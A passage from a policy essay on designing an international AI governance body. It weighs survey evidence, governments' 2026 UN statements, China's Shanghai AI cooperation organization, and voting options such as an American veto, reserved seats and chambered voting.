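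The best recent evidence on AI itself comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared proposals for regulating AI that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

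Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international rules. The Chinese preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference. Across all seven countries, the gap between international and national rules was only about 3 percentage points, whereas people chose safety-first proposals 12 points more often than innovation-first ones. Support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace.

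Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask how an international body should vote, so we don't know how Brazilians or Indians would judge an American veto over AI rules. Since people in their study cared much more about safety than about the level of government, a body that visibly prevented accidents might win their support despite unequal votes, but it would probably lose that support if a veto stopped it from preventing an accident.

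### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments have become much more interested in AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed agreed levels of capability. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at its launch (Stanciuc,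 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The appeal doesn't mention voting rules, which probably made it easier to sign.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. In July he had told a conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His July remarks would still fit a body in which every country can speak but only a few can block decisions.

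The speeches collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) show that other governments want different things. Some want a say in the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that rules on AI must be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister asked for an African stake in writing them. Others are more worried about access. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Bangladesh wanted technology transfer and affordable access.

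A third group of governments has made arguments similar to Washington's. India defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating in advance. These governments might welcome an opt-out that they could use themselves, but they would have less reason to welcome an American veto, because it would protect American freedom of action and not theirs.

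The split between voice and access affects how much a veto would damage the body's legitimacy abroad. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The submissions are not a random sample, but the result suggests that many governments would care more about what an AI body gives them than about how it votes.

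White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the result as isolation. That seems fair on safety rules, but the United States has partners on AI in general. In June, 34 countries joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach.

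### Would an American veto drive states to Shanghai?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai had 37 countries by August 2026, according to SESEC: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. The agreement takes effect after two more ratifications.

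China offers these countries training, technology and partners. An American veto did not drive them to China's organisation, because no AI body with such a veto exists. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* says the organisation mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and attributes its appeal to the promise of spreading AI capabilities to states that lack them.

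Joining it does not mean choosing China's side either. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are members, and all three signed the September appeal. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Several governments that asked for more say or more access in September, including Barbados, Bangladesh and Nigeria, were not on SESEC's list.

Suppose, using invented figures, that access to American technology through an AI body is worth 10 to a country, that having less say than the great powers reduces that value by 4, and that membership of the Chinese body in Shanghai is worth 7. If the country can join both, it gains 6 from the American-backed body and 7 from the Chinese one, so it joins both despite the unequal votes. If Washington makes it choose, it joins the Chinese body. With an equal vote, the American-backed body would be worth the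 full 10, and the country would choose that instead. An American veto therefore does much more damage if Washington also makes countries choose.

An American veto would also give China a good argument that its own organisation in Shanghai treats members more equally. Magliveras describes no veto for China there, so the other members could outvote it. China might still get its way as the host and main supplier of technology, and SESEC asks whether members will simply end up adopting Chinese standards. Even so, a diplomat comparing the two texts would see that the Chinese one gives members equal votes.

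### Would China accept less than an equal veto?

China doesn't insist on a veto everywhere. It accepts the American advantage at the IMF, agreed to equal shares in the New Development Bank, and can be outvoted on the IAEA's board.

Because an AI body could regulate work inside Chinese laboratories, China would probably accept binding limits on advanced AI only if both it and the United States had a veto or neither did. China might still join a body with only an American veto if the United States offered it something large, such as access to the best chips, but supplying those chips would defeat the purpose of current American export controls.

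The two governments can make narrower deals. The Center on International Cooperation notes that they reached one on AI incidents in September. Such a deal between equals avoids the question of who can outvote whom, but it gives other countries no say.

### What states accept in return for something else

Defenders of unequal rules can point out that most countries already live with them. Nearly every country belongs to the UN despite the veto, and 191 belong to the IMF despite its weighted voting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has joined, is a closer parallel for AI. It recognises five states as nuclear powers, and its other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours won't build bombs, and a promise that the five will negotiate on disarmament.

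Acceptance of this kind can be weak. India has always called the treaty discriminatory and never signed it, and it later built nuclear weapons. Many members think the five have not kept their promise on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, in talks that none of the nuclear powers attended. That treaty binds no nuclear-armed state, but its adoption shows that governments can stay in an unequal system for decades and still work against it.

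An AI body could offer a similar exchange. Members without frontier laboratories might get computing time, safety tests of the models their citizens use, warnings about incidents and help with regulation. For governments that put capacity first, these benefits could matter more than extra votes. They would do less for Barbados or South Africa, which asked for a part in writing the rules. The benefits would also have to arrive on time. If they depended on Congress approving money every year, members could have unequal votes and get nothing in return.

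### Making unequal rules easier to accept

Negotiators could also soften the inequality itself, for example by reserving seats for countries without AI laboratories. This would give those countries information and a voice, though not the power to stop anything. How much reserved seats help can depend on how countries share them. In 2010 the World Bank added a third African seat to its board because two directors each represented more than 20 countries. According to Vestergaard and Wade, three countries then took the new seat, leaving the other two directors nearly as overloaded as before.

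Chambered voting lets the weaker side block a rule. The United States and China could each hold a veto, and a new rule could also need a majority in a chamber of members without frontier laboratories. The two powers could then not use the body to impose rules on everybody else, which would address Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping. Unlike the seabed chambers, this one would need to protect most members from a powerful few. It could not revive a rule that Washington had vetoed, and it would slow the body down. If the two powers agreed on half of all proposals and the chamber accepted 80 percent of those, only 40 percent would pass.

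The treaty could require a state that uses its veto to publish its reasons. This would put very little burden on the United States, but the UN's debates after vetoes suggest that it wouldn't change much. A stricter version would require the state to name the change that would let it vote yes, so that other members could test whether its objection was sincere. Governments would presumably want an exception for secret intelligence, and they could use it to withhold most of their real reasons.

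Adding veto holders fits what people told Ghassim and colleagues, but every new holder makes deadlock more likely. *Vetoes and the UN Charter* (2024) argues that the wide support for the UN pledges of veto restraint is a sign of frustration. In an AI treaty, however, such a pledge would need to be binding to reassure anybody.

Review dates are attractive because they let a government accept unequal rules for now, but the World Bank's experience is discouraging. Its members promised reviews every five years but did not promise to change anything, and by the time they started the 2015 review, many directors were tired of the subject. A review needs a default that takes effect if members can't agree, but U.S. senators would object to that default as they would to any veto that could expire.

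One compromise would fix the American share of the votes just above the level needed to block decisions and let a formula redistribute the rest automatically. Intelsat's first agreement similarly guaranteed the United States a majority. Suppose the United States always had 16 percent of the votes, decisions needed 85 percent, and the formula divided the other 84 percent by economic output. Growing countries such as India and Indonesia would gain votes without needing other members' approval. On the rounded output figures used earlier, China would get about 20 percent of the votes (18/74 × 84), so it could block decisions too.
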